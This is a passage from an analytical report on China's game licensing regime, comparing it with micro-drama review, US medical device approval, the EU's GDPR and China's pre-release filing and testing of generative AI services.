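Small companies used existing licences. Chen and Jiang write that a trade in licences grew from April 2018, just after approvals stopped. They report that more than 7,000 games were waiting when approvals resumed that December. Their legal analysis relies on regulations and industry articles, so it describes how the trade worked but not how large it was.

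Some companies released one licensed game many times, changing the name, story or characters each time. Each version appeared as a separate product in app stores and advertising, which brought in more players for little extra work. Hardly any of these titles were new games, so a count of app store titles before 2020 would overstate innovation.

Other companies paid for the right to operate an old licensed game and put a new game in its place. Xiamen's cultural market enforcement team (2024) describes a case in which a company founded on 1 November 2023 changed the opening screens of two unlicensed games to show the licence details of two licensed ones. It offered the games through more than ten platforms, which took a share of the revenue. By 12 April 2024 it had received 13,927 yuan, which did not cover its costs. The team ordered it to delete the games and fined it 69,638 yuan.

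The fine was five times the company's revenue, the lowest multiple the rules allow for revenue above 10,000 yuan. Ignoring costs and future sales, a fine of that size makes the practice unprofitable only if the company expects to be caught more than one time in five. The team reported that the case helped it work out how to prove such violations, which suggests that it did not routinely catch them.

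The officials blamed tighter licensing, which left new games without approval while old licensed games had no players. But the company began in November 2023, when regulators had been issuing licences monthly for over a year. A shortage of licences and long waits can therefore keep the trade going without a freeze.

Enforcement reaches very small operators. In January 2025 the same Xiamen cultural market enforcement team (厦门市文化市场综合执法支队) fined one man 55,000 yuan for running a renamed foreign aircraft game without a licence. His online shop had taken 11,100 yuan from players, and he had refunded 9,600 of it.

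### Which routes did regulators close?

Regulators have acted against almost all of these routes, but they have closed few of them completely. App stores did much of the enforcement. Huawei now asks for a licence number for every game in its app store and lists no exception for games funded by advertising. Each game's name must match its approval, and a developer can use a copyright certificate for only one game.

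| Route | Action against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising-funded games in app stores | First fines in June 2022; Huawei asks for a licence | Closed at least on Huawei's store |
| Advertising-funded mini-games | Compulsory registration since 2023 | Open, with checks by the platform |
| International version of Steam | Unofficial block in late 2021 | Available again in 2022 |
| Free public tests | Draft rules of 2023 proposed a cap of 20,000 testers | Draft withdrawn |
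| Many versions of one licensed game | Beijing officials announced strict checks in February 2020 | Much harder in the main app stores |
| Games under rented licences | Fines | Illegal, but in use in 2023–24 |

The Beijing checks hurt small companies most. Chen and Jiang expected many businesses that relied on releasing several versions to close, while the largest companies could still use free public tests. They advised small companies to spend more on research and development, even though these companies were losing income.

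According to 许 and colleagues, the draft rules of 2023 would have capped the number of testers and made companies report each test to the provincial authorities in advance. The draft proposed separate rules for simple domestic mini-games with no story or purchases, so even a strict regulator seems to have seen little reason to review each one like a large game.

### Did fewer licences mean better games?

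Many people in the industry hoped that fewer approvals would lead to better games. In late 2018 one founder told Caixin Global that the crackdown would push companies to offer better games and services, which would benefit players. The regulator had the same aim when it began refusing copied games in 2019 and scoring games for originality in 2021. The case for scarcity is that a company with few licences will spend more on each game, and that fewer cheap copies will leave more room for good work.

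Davies found that many independent developers saw the restrictions as frustrating but well meant, because they disliked the same games the government did. His main contact, the developer and games historian Tony Xiong, divided the industry into "Original" games and "Capital" games, which copy profitable formulas and press players to spend. Xiong thought many Capital games should never have been made, but he also said that "a lot of good games and game makers suffer in the process". He expected better-informed players, more than the government, to end the problem. One developer told Davies that the freeze had brought more attention to his work, because fewer commercial games were coming out.

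Davies collected these accounts during the freeze, which makes them valuable, but they come from people with less to lose than most. Many made games in their spare time while working for technology companies, and several thought of their games as art. Developers whose wages depended on a licence might have answered differently, and those whose studios had already closed were less likely to be at the events he attended.

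The move towards original games also began before the freezes. Davies dates it to the years between 2009 and 2014, when developers who were tired of copying left large companies to start their own studios, including Coconut Island Games in Shanghai. In 2014 the British puzzle game Monument Valley showed many of them that a phone game could be both beautiful and profitable. Gao Ming, the head of a Beijing studio, wrote in 2018 that even companies known for copying were trying to change because players now wanted quality. If he was right, player demand was already pushing the industry in that direction.

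The two most famous successes don't show that scarcity worked either. By most accounts, miHoYo began work on Genshin Impact in 2017, before the first freeze, and Game Science began Black Myth: Wukong in 2018. Both projects therefore started before the regulator began refusing copies or scoring games for originality. The first freeze could have influenced Game Science's plans, since the studio could sell a PC game on Steam whatever happened to approvals. In that case, the ability to sell without a licence would deserve the credit, not the regulator's selection of better games.

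Black Myth sold more than 4.5 million copies worldwide on its first day and earned over 1.5 billion yuan, according to Tencent's research institute (2024). But one hit does not show that the industry as a whole improved. Console revenue in China fell 7% in the first half of 2026, which 陈 attributes mainly to fading interest in Black Myth and the small contribution of newer games.

A simple calculation shows how much quality would have to rise to make up for the lost games:

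good games = games approved × share of them that are good

Approvals fell from about 9,100 in 2017 to 1,550 in 2019. For the number of good games to stay the same, their share of approvals would have had to rise almost sixfold, or nearly fourfold leaving out poker and mahjong games. This is possible if most of the missing games were low-quality copies, but nobody has counted them.

Higher average quality is weak evidence that players are better off. If a regulator removes 1,000 bad games and changes nothing else, the average goes up, but players have no more good games than before. Scarcity helps only if it leads someone to make a good game that would not otherwise exist.

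The studios that closed might have made outstanding games too, since Game Science made one as a fairly small company. Looking only at successful games leaves out whatever those studios would have made.

### Research spending and patents

Research spending would be a better test than a few famous games, but the studies found so far don't settle the question. Xu's *Literature Review on China's Online Gaming Industry from a Policy Perspective* covers 58 papers, selected from 238 found in the main Chinese academic database. It reports results on subsidies, children's playing time and exports, but no estimate of how licences or the freezes affected research spending or patents.

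The closest result in Xu's paper is that subsidies reduced companies' own research spending. Xu attributes this to a 2019 study by Zhang, but the reference list does not include that study, so the result is hard to check. Subsidies also give companies money, whereas a freeze takes income away, and the two could affect research differently.

Xu also reports that the NPPA credits strict approvals with a 50% drop in copyright lawsuits after the 2018 freeze, again without listing the source. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that copying became rarer, because new licences fell by more than 80%. Lawsuits per new game would therefore have gone up, although some lawsuits concern older games.

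Researchers could run a better study using the research spending that listed companies publish. They could compare companies that already held licences for most of their planned games in July 2021 with those still waiting, and follow both groups' spending and patents for several years. This would leave out private studios, including most small ones, so it could miss the largest losses.

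## Do other approval systems show the same pattern?

Approval before release can hold a company back by being strict or by being unpredictable. Strict review requires a lot, such as expensive trials, or rejects many products. Under unpredictable review, a company can't tell how long the decision will take or what the reviewers want. Chinese game licensing has been both, so it is hard to tell from games alone which did more harm. The rules for Chinese micro-dramas, American medical devices and data protection in the EU combine strictness and unpredictability in different proportions.

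Unpredictable approval times can ruin a small firm even when the average wait stays the same. Suppose a studio has enough money to wait ten months for approval of its only game. One regulator always takes nine months. Another takes three months for half of games and fifteen for the rest, which also averages nine. The studio survives under the first regulator but has an even chance of running out of money under the second. A publisher with 40 games in the queue could survive under either, because the second regulator would approve about 20 of them in three months.

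### Chinese micro-dramas

Micro-dramas are serials made for phones, with episodes that last from under a minute to about 15 minutes. They are regulated by the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), which took over broadcasting when the government broke up SAPPRFT in 2018. Much of its early enforcement targeted series that were already online. Between late 2022 and early 2023, regulators removed more than 25,000 series, with nearly 1.4 million episodes in total, for explicit, violent or low-quality content, according to The Laotian Times' *China to Tighten Control Over Micro-Drama Content* (2026).

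In June 2024 the NRTA began grading series by budget, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported. Producers of "key" series, which cost at least 1 million yuan, file with the NRTA. Provincial authorities review series that cost between 300,000 and 1 million yuan, and video platforms review anything cheaper. *Tighter control over micro drama industry in China* (2025), an article in the Hong Kong student magazine Varsity, reports that a series on politics, military affairs, diplomacy or national security counts as key regardless of its budget.

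In February 2025 the NRTA went further and required every micro-drama to have a distribution permit before release. Platforms may not host or promote a series without approval. Varsity says the national regulator reviews the key series, while Sixth Tone says the provinces do. Perhaps producers register their shooting plans nationally, as China Daily reported, and then send the finished series to the province.

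Reviewers can get through a lot of material this way. Global Times reported that reviewers had approved 220,000 episodes by the time grading began. At 56 episodes each, that is about 3,900 series, nearly three times the number of games the NPPA licensed in 2024. A series made for a few hundred thousand yuan is presumably much quicker to check than a game, so the comparison is weak evidence of which regulator works harder.

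The table lists the rules alongside the size of the market. The 2023 revenue is calculated from the growth rate that China Daily reported for 2024, and the 2025 viewer count comes from Zhang's *China drafts micro-drama rules as users hit 696 million*.

| Period | Rules and removals | Market in China |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Over 25,000 series removed | – |
| 2023 | – | about 37.4 billion yuan |
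| 2024 | Platforms remove more titles; grading by budget from June | 50.4 billion yuan (+34.9%); 576 million viewers in June |
| 2025 | Permit for every series from February | 696 million viewers by July |
| 2026 | National content campaign; draft of new rules | – |

The sector grew while control tightened, and in 2024 it earned more than China's cinemas, but most of that growth came before every series needed a permit. The number of viewers is better evidence. It rose 21% in the 13 months to July 2025, and the permit rule applied for the last five of those months. Even this increase doesn't show that producers were unharmed, because a market can grow while fewer companies supply it. Game revenue, for example, grew after the first freeze despite far fewer licences.

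Delegated review may be one reason the micro-drama sector has had no freeze. When dozens of provinces and platforms each review their own share, a reshuffle in Beijing like the one in 2018 stops less of the work. But micro-dramas also differ from games in that they cost less to make, so a producer loses less while waiting, and their audience was still growing quickly.

Approval has not protected micro-drama producers from later intervention. In June 2026 the NRTA ordered local authorities to act against violent revenge plots, soft pornography and excessive displays of wealth, according to The Nation's *China targets micro-dramas in nationwide content crackdown* (2026). Officials had series suspended or changed, although by then every new series should already have passed review. The NRTA has also published draft rules that sort series into three categories by investment and subject, and add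 law enforcement and the courts to the sensitive subjects. Jiemian News' *China proposes tiered regulatory framework for short-form dramas* reports that detailed standards for the categories will come separately. Until those standards are published, a producer planning a low-budget police drama cannot be sure which requirements will apply.

The NRTA credits graded review with a surge in high-quality series, but the regulator is judging its own policy. The biggest budgets have risen, with nine projects costing more than 10 million yuan each by 2026, according to AAP's *Micro-Dramas Take Center Stage at the Shanghai TV Festival*. However, a fast-growing market would attract bigger budgets anyway. Speakers at the festival also described growing audiences abroad and credited AI translation with making exports easier. They were giving impressions rather than sales figures, and cheaper translation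 would help exporters whether or not review at home was strict.

### Medical devices: the cost of going first

Medical devices allow a closer look at unpredictability because American regulators have kept records of individual approvals for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker or an artificial heart valve, before a company can sell it. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) measured how long these approvals took between 1977 and 2007. The FDA gives each narrow type of device a product code, and Stern compared the first device in each code with later ones.

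The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the second. Stern kept this result in the published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). A pioneer can expect to have the market to itself for about three to four years, so the extra wait equals 16% to 21% of that time. By Stern's rough calculation, the wait costs about 8% of the device's lifetime earnings.

New drugs show the opposite pattern. The first drug for a disease took 19.3 months on average, against 23.5 for all drugs. One likely reason is that nearly every drug goes through the same three phases of trials, so companies know what to submit. Device trials take many forms, and the first applicant may learn what the FDA wants only by applying. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which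 took three more years and cost $30 million.

Reviewers might also be slow with a pioneer because the technology is new to them. Stern tested this with about 180 heart devices, using the fact that the FDA sometimes creates a new code for a changed design of a familiar device. For example, implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, were first approved in 1984, and models with two electrodes got their own code in 1997. The first device in a new code waited five to seven months longer, even after Stern controlled for whether the technology was new. The newness of the technology had no measurable effect beyond that.

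Stern concludes that unfamiliar technology is not the main cause of the delay. The test is weaker than it sounds, because the devices fall into only eight kinds, so only eight devices could be the first of their kind. The estimated effect of new technology has a margin of error of about 11 months in either direction, so the effect could still be large.

### What published criteria changed

The FDA sometimes publishes guidance that tells companies what evidence it expects for a type of device. For drug-eluting stents, which are small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, it did so only in 2008. By then five of these stents had gone to the FDA for approval and four had received it. Stern compared approval times before and after four such documents:

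| Type of device | Months to approval before guidance | Months to approval after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents in blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Devices that treat heart rhythm by catheter | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Some of this improvement might have happened without guidance, so Stern also matched each device with two similar ones that had no FDA guidance. In that comparison, guidance shortened approval by 6.1 months, or 41%. But only 15 of the 64 approvals came after the guidance. The FDA may also write guidance once its reviewers understand a device well, and that understanding alone would speed up approval.

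If the estimate is roughly right, a regulator can shorten waits considerably by explaining its requirements, without necessarily relaxing them. This is the best evidence that unpredictable review is harmful in itself. Criteria probably help most when companies can test their products against them, which stent makers can do but Chinese game studios mostly cannot.

Stern also found that, among companies that made heart devices, small private firms were 7% to 17% of the pioneers and 14% to 23% of the followers, depending on the definition of a small firm. The gap fits the idea that small firms cannot afford the longer wait, but it is at best borderline statistically significant. Small firms may also have less money for the research that a new kind of device needs.

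### What happened when approval got easier

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) measures the effect of strictness by studying types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lighter category. Class III, the strictest, generally requires clinical evidence, and companies in a 2010 survey put the average cost of approval at $75 million. Class II usually requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, with an average cost of $24 million and an average delay of ten months. Class I mostly requires only registration.

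Device makers find it hard to predict when the FDA will reclassify a device, which makes the changes useful for a difference-in-differences study. Rogers gave each reclassified type its own comparison groups. One had device types with similar numbers of patents and submissions before the change, another had devices for similar ailments, and a third had types that the FDA reclassified only later. Rogers then pooled the results, an approach economists call a stacked design. The reclassified types and their comparison groups had followed similar trends for about a decade before the changes.

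| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | +140% or more | +62% (uncertain) |
| Firms entering for the first time | +600% in device submissions | +72% in patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | −32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the device | Possibly higher | −61% to −71% |

The percentages are so large partly because the starting numbers were small. A typical Class III type attracted 0.1 new firms a year, so a 600% rise means about seven new firms in ten years instead of one. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* gives an earlier version of the results in absolute terms. Companies filed 15 more patents a year for each type, from a base of 8, and submitted 2.3 more new devices, from a base of 0.5. The results for Class III also rest on only 12 reclassifications.

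Inexperienced firms responded most to a move from Class III to Class II. Rogers measured experience by how many days of FDA delay a company had been through. After the move, submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of companies and by about 50% among the most experienced quarter. The smallest firms also had the largest increases in patents. Companies that know how to get through approval lose some of their advantage when approval becomes easier. Experience with the Chinese regulator may have given large game publishers a similar advantage.

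Submissions jumped almost at once, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that part of the jump came from products that companies had already finished, or were already selling in Europe, but had not thought worth taking through the old process. These resemble the Chinese games that launched soon after their licences arrived in 2022. The slower rise in patents is better evidence that strict review had discouraged new work. Rogers also found no change in patents for similar devices that stayed in the same class, so inventors do not seem to have switched from one type to another.

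The study cannot show what would happen if a regulator removed strict review from a new technology, because the devices the FDA reclassified were established ones that it considered less risky. Among types moved out of Class III, Rogers estimates that the share of reports involving serious harm fell only for those more than about 30 years old and tended to rise for younger ones. The safety gains in Class I also depended on the threat of lawsuits, since firms there lose a legal defence that FDA clearance had given them, and the gains came mainly at large firms with money to lose.

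### The EU's data protection law: costs without approval

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the cost of releasing an app without requiring approval first. It took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU passed it, and applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Companies are responsible for meeting its conditions and can be fined up to 4% of annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger, if they don't.

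Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available fell by about a third during 2018, from 2.8 million. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3.3% of use. New app launches fell by 47.2% after GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect.

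The fall in new apps matters more, because some of the missing ones would have been popular. Total use of new apps fell by 45.3%, almost as much as their number. It would have fallen much less if developers could tell in advance which apps would fail, because they would have dropped mainly those. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so success was only slightly predictable.

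Janßen and colleagues then estimated what users lost in the long run. In simplified form, their model is:

value to users ∝ (number of apps)^(1 − σ)

Here σ measures how easily one app replaces another. If σ is 1, the apps are interchangeable and users lose nothing when some disappear. The estimate was 0.36. With 47.2% fewer apps, the value to users falls to 0.528^0.64, or about 66% of its earlier level. The full model, in which people can also install nothing, gives a loss of 32%.

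If success in games is as hard to predict as success in apps, a regulator that licenses fewer games will block some hits along with the bad games. This assumes that the NPPA's reviewers are no better at picking successful games than app developers were at judging their own apps.

Researchers disagree about whether the law caused the losses. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group because the law affected developers everywhere. In the following year 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, while the share for six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, offer another explanation. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that did not meet a minimum technical standard. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 in one day in late March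 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop.

Some of the evidence that the law caused apps to leave fits Google's purge equally well. The apps that left had received few updates. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers avoiding the cost of complying, but a purge of outdated apps would remove the same apps. Apps that asked for sensitive data were also about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was acting against some of these because they lacked a privacy policy.

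The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's purge, because new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018. But new apps had begun to decline on both stores before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was filling up. The most direct evidence that the law mattered is a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already developed.

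### What recurs, and what varies

The most consistent result is that fewer new firms or products appear when releasing them costs more. Rogers provides the strongest evidence, and the German survey shows the same pattern on a small scale where no approval was required. Some of the loss attributed to game licensing would therefore probably follow from any rule that made games expensive to release. The micro-drama figures cover viewers and money, not producers, so they neither support nor contradict this result.

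Harm to small firms also recurs, but the evidence for it is weaker. It is clear in the study of eased device approval and borderline in Stern's study. In the app data, the harm fell on apps with few users, but a large company can own many such apps.

The evidence is weaker that developers move to less regulated products, as some Chinese studios did with mini-games. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44% after the EU law, but some of that decline began earlier. Micro-drama producers have an obvious reason to keep budgets below 300,000 yuan, because platforms review those series. But without figures on how many series cost just under that amount, it is only a guess that producers do this.

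Among the features that might soften the effects of approval, published criteria have the best evidence and deadlines have much less. Developers knew the date of the EU law two years ahead and still withdrew apps when it arrived. They could know the date without knowing how to comply, and 36% of the German developers said they lacked knowledge of the details. One had removed several small apps partly because of an "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". Written deadlines can also fail in practice, as game publishers found after 2016.

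Delegated review lets a regulator handle more products, but it gives the reviewing companies new power over possible competitors. A video platform that checks low-budget micro-dramas also earns money from them and may make its own, so a small producer depends on a possible competitor for clearance. The regulator can still override that clearance with a campaign like the one in June 2026.

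## How does China approve generative AI before release?

Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, it must go through a procedure called filing (*beian*), run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The state publishes test criteria, and provincial offices do the first review. A company can train a model and use it internally without filing, because the requirement covers only services offered to the public.

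### The 2023 rules and the research exemption

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the main rules in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

The draft of 11 April would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before opening a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text limits this duty to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means those that could influence what people think or help them organise. Han Kun (2023) also found the final version more tolerant of immature services.

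The narrower wording excludes fewer services than it seems to, because the rules define neither phrase. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare China's registers with Britain's in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. They report that in practice the duty covers all AI services open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and APIs (the connections through which other software uses a model).

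Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model, use it for its own research and sell access to it abroad before the CAC reviews it. Game studios can also develop and export games without approval, but an unreleased model is far more useful to its developer than an unreleased game, because it can write code or produce training data for the next model.

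### Two registers and a lighter procedure

The CAC keeps one register of algorithms and another of generative AI services. A public chatbot normally has to be on both.

The algorithm register is older and began with rules of March 2022 on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). In January 2023 new rules extended it to AI-generated text, images and voices, and to companies that supply this technology to other businesses. Companies file online, giving their own details, a description of the algorithm, a report on the risks and a short summary for the public.

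Pi and colleagues found that by November 2025 this register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, and that nearly nine in ten entries concerned generative AI. The register is a poor guide to how many models exist. Tencent had 33 entries, while DeepSeek, whose model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, had two.

The second register lists generative AI services whose underlying model the state has assessed. For this register, the company must also explain its training data and safety measures, and officials test the model themselves.

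Products built on a model already on this second register go through a lighter procedure, registration (*dengji*), at the local internet office. By 31 October 2026 the state had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each application must show users which model it runs on and the filing or registration number.

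Companies often misunderstand this last duty. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, describe a company that added a filed model to its own product and assumed the model's filing covered the product. Inspectors ordered the company to complete the procedure for the product as well.

### How a company files a model

The city government of Guangzhou sets out the steps in a guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

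1. The company contacts the internet office of its province and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents, assesses the model's safety itself and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
4. The provincial office passes the file to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the model a second time.
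5. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number and the CAC publishes the entry. If it fails, the company has to file again from the start.

The file includes the safety assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Applications that only need registration can leave out the safety assessment. The company must also provide two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one without, so officials can see what the model itself produces, including anything the filters would block.

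Companies register algorithms entirely online, but filing a model also involves meetings and repeated tests with the provincial office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for these meetings and tests. They also doubt that officials can fully check such detailed files. Some local governments pay companies to go through the process. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

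### What the test measures

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, which CSET also translated and which named more than 30 risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark for filing in practice.

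The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, separatism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers, which apply to sensitive uses such as medical or financial services.

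The company writes its own test questions. At least 50 must cover each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole set must contain at least 2,000. The main tests are:

| What the company tests | Minimum test set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that could produce harmful content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
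| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

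A model cannot pass by refusing everything political, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. It has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than avoiding them.

Unlike a game studio, an AI company can run these tests before it applies, but a model close to the pass mark can still fail by chance. Suppose a model correctly refuses 96% of the questions it should refuse. In a random sample of 300 such questions, it would answer 12 on average, but it would exceed the limit of 15 about 15% of the time. If it also wrongly refuses 4% of the questions it should answer, it would fail at least one of the two tests about 28% of the time. A careful company will therefore aim well above the pass marks.

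People also have to judge each answer, and they may disagree about what harms the national image. Guangzhou's guide does not give the questions or pass marks that officials use in their tests, so a good result in a company's own tests does not guarantee approval.

The test mainly checks what a model says to users, and much less what it can do. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model that evades human control, although some answers on these subjects might count as endangering national security. Greater capability does not in itself make it harder for a model to pass.

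Several of the companies that have to meet the standard helped write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Their staff may have understood the requirements before smaller competitors did. CSET questions how strictly the state can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Updates, open weights and foreign models

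Developers change AI models much more often than studios release games, so the delay approval can cause depends largely on the rules for updates. The standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update and keep the records. The company must also report, within ten working days, changes to the information it filed. Neither rule requires the state to test the new version before users receive it.

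The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported 133 new filings in September and October 2026 and a change to only one existing filing. Companies almost certainly updated more than one model in that time, so most updates probably do not go back to the CAC. However, some of the new filings may be for new versions of older services, and the standard does not define an "important" update.

A company that would only need to register its use of someone else's model may have to complete a filing if it changes the model. Writing new instructions for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents usually doesn't change the model's status, but further training that gives the company its own distinct model can require a new filing. 朱 and 吕 found no published threshold for how much training requires one, so a small company adapting a filed model may not know which procedure applies.

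The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight models, so it is unclear whether releasing one requires a filing. It probably does not, because publishing a model's parameters for download does not look like providing a service to the public. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public under its own name does have to file, so the duty falls on whoever offers the service, even if they had no part in training the model.

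According to 朱 and 吕, a company generally needs neither filing nor registration to let its staff use an AI tool or to build one only for them. Laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply.

The rules are less clear for models sold to businesses. The Interim Measures count a company that offers a model through an API as a provider, but they apply only to services for the public. A supplier whose customers use its model only internally may therefore fall outside them, though it may still have to join the algorithm register. If a customer puts the model into a public app, the app needs registration if the model is on the state's list and filing if it is not.

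A company that offers a foreign model to the mainland public has the same duty to file. If its app relies on an unfiled foreign model, it cannot use the lighter procedure, which exists only for filed models. The company would have to file the model itself and explain its training data, which the foreign developer may not disclose. Article 20 allows the CAC to have other authorities block foreign services that break the rules.

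On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked the necessary permits, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). As with games, the state enforces the rules partly through the companies that distribute the product.

### Newer rules on labels, companions and agents

Since 2025 regulators have kept the filing system and added duties for particular kinds of AI. The broadest duty requires providers to label AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as a main driver of enforcement in 2026. Labelling adds work to a launch, but a company can plan for it because no official has to judge the model first.

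Companion services, which imitate a person and build a continuing emotional relationship with the user, have had their own rules since 15 July 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) places these rules among several measures from the same few weeks, including a draft on digital humans and new rules on ethics review. The ethics rules turn general principles into procedures that institutions must follow. Ethics review normally concerns research, so it may apply to work that the Interim Measures exempt.

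Companion services also need a security assessment. According to a University of Cologne blog post, they need one at launch, after a major technical change, and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds may come from the draft rules, and regulators later relaxed several of the draft's requirements. The final rules also ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The first companion service completed its filing in September or October 2026.

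Rules for agents, which carry out tasks for a user, came next. On 6 November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with an agent installed. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), manufacturers must have the agent checked during the tests a device already needs for its network licence. They must also report major changes and have the device tested again.

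Xinhua reported that companies must also draw up a plan, submit it to experts and ask for comments before sending an upgraded agent to devices already in use. This is stricter than the treatment of chatbot updates. It applies to agents that come with a device, not to every agent a person might use on a website.

China still has no general AI law. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃, 2026), published in Caixin on 4 November, reports that the government plans to speed up work on one. According to AI Safety in China, legal scholars have published three model laws, and the revised Cybersecurity Law contains a clause on AI. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the general rules for internet services, which would require security assessments of services able to influence public opinion, according to *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (央视新闻, 2026). This would base the assessments on an administrative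 regulation, which ranks above the Interim Measures.

### Is filing an approval?

The written rules distinguish filing from licensing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 algorithm rules, which tell companies to file within ten working days after their service begins. Article 23 deals separately with administrative permits, which a company must obtain if another law requires them. Someone who read only these texts could conclude that a company may launch first and inform the state afterwards.

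For models, the process is called filing but works as approval in practice. Provincial and national officials test the model, and a company whose model fails receives no filing number. Guangzhou's guide describes the provincial stage with the word for examining and approving (*shenpi*), and Pi and colleagues classify the system as approval before market entry. The state press also calls it approval, as in China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026).

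Registering an application is closer to record-keeping than filing a model is. The local office asks who runs the product and which filed model it uses, and Pi and colleagues describe no substantive approval at this stage. The office can still ask for more documents, so the difference is one of degree.

| | Game licence | Filing of a generative AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Province, then NPPA | Province, then CAC |
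| Criteria | Scores from 0 to 5, mostly for taste and politics | Numerical pass marks, mostly for political and legal risks |
| New version | A sequel or large expansion needs a new licence | The company repeats its own tests and reports changes |
| Products built on an approved one | Each game needs its own licence | Lighter registration if the product directly uses a filed model |
| Deadline for a decision | Only for simple games | None in the Interim Measures |

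The state also punishes companies that skip the procedure. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to 朱 and 吕. That figure covers all kinds of violation, not just missing filings.

### How long does filing take?

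There is no reliable average for how long approval takes. The 2022 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete file, but the model is tested separately, and Guangzhou's guide sets no time limit for the tests. Consultants who prepare filings commonly quote three to six months, based on their own clients. There are no official figures to check that range against. The CAC's notices count completed filings but don't include application dates.

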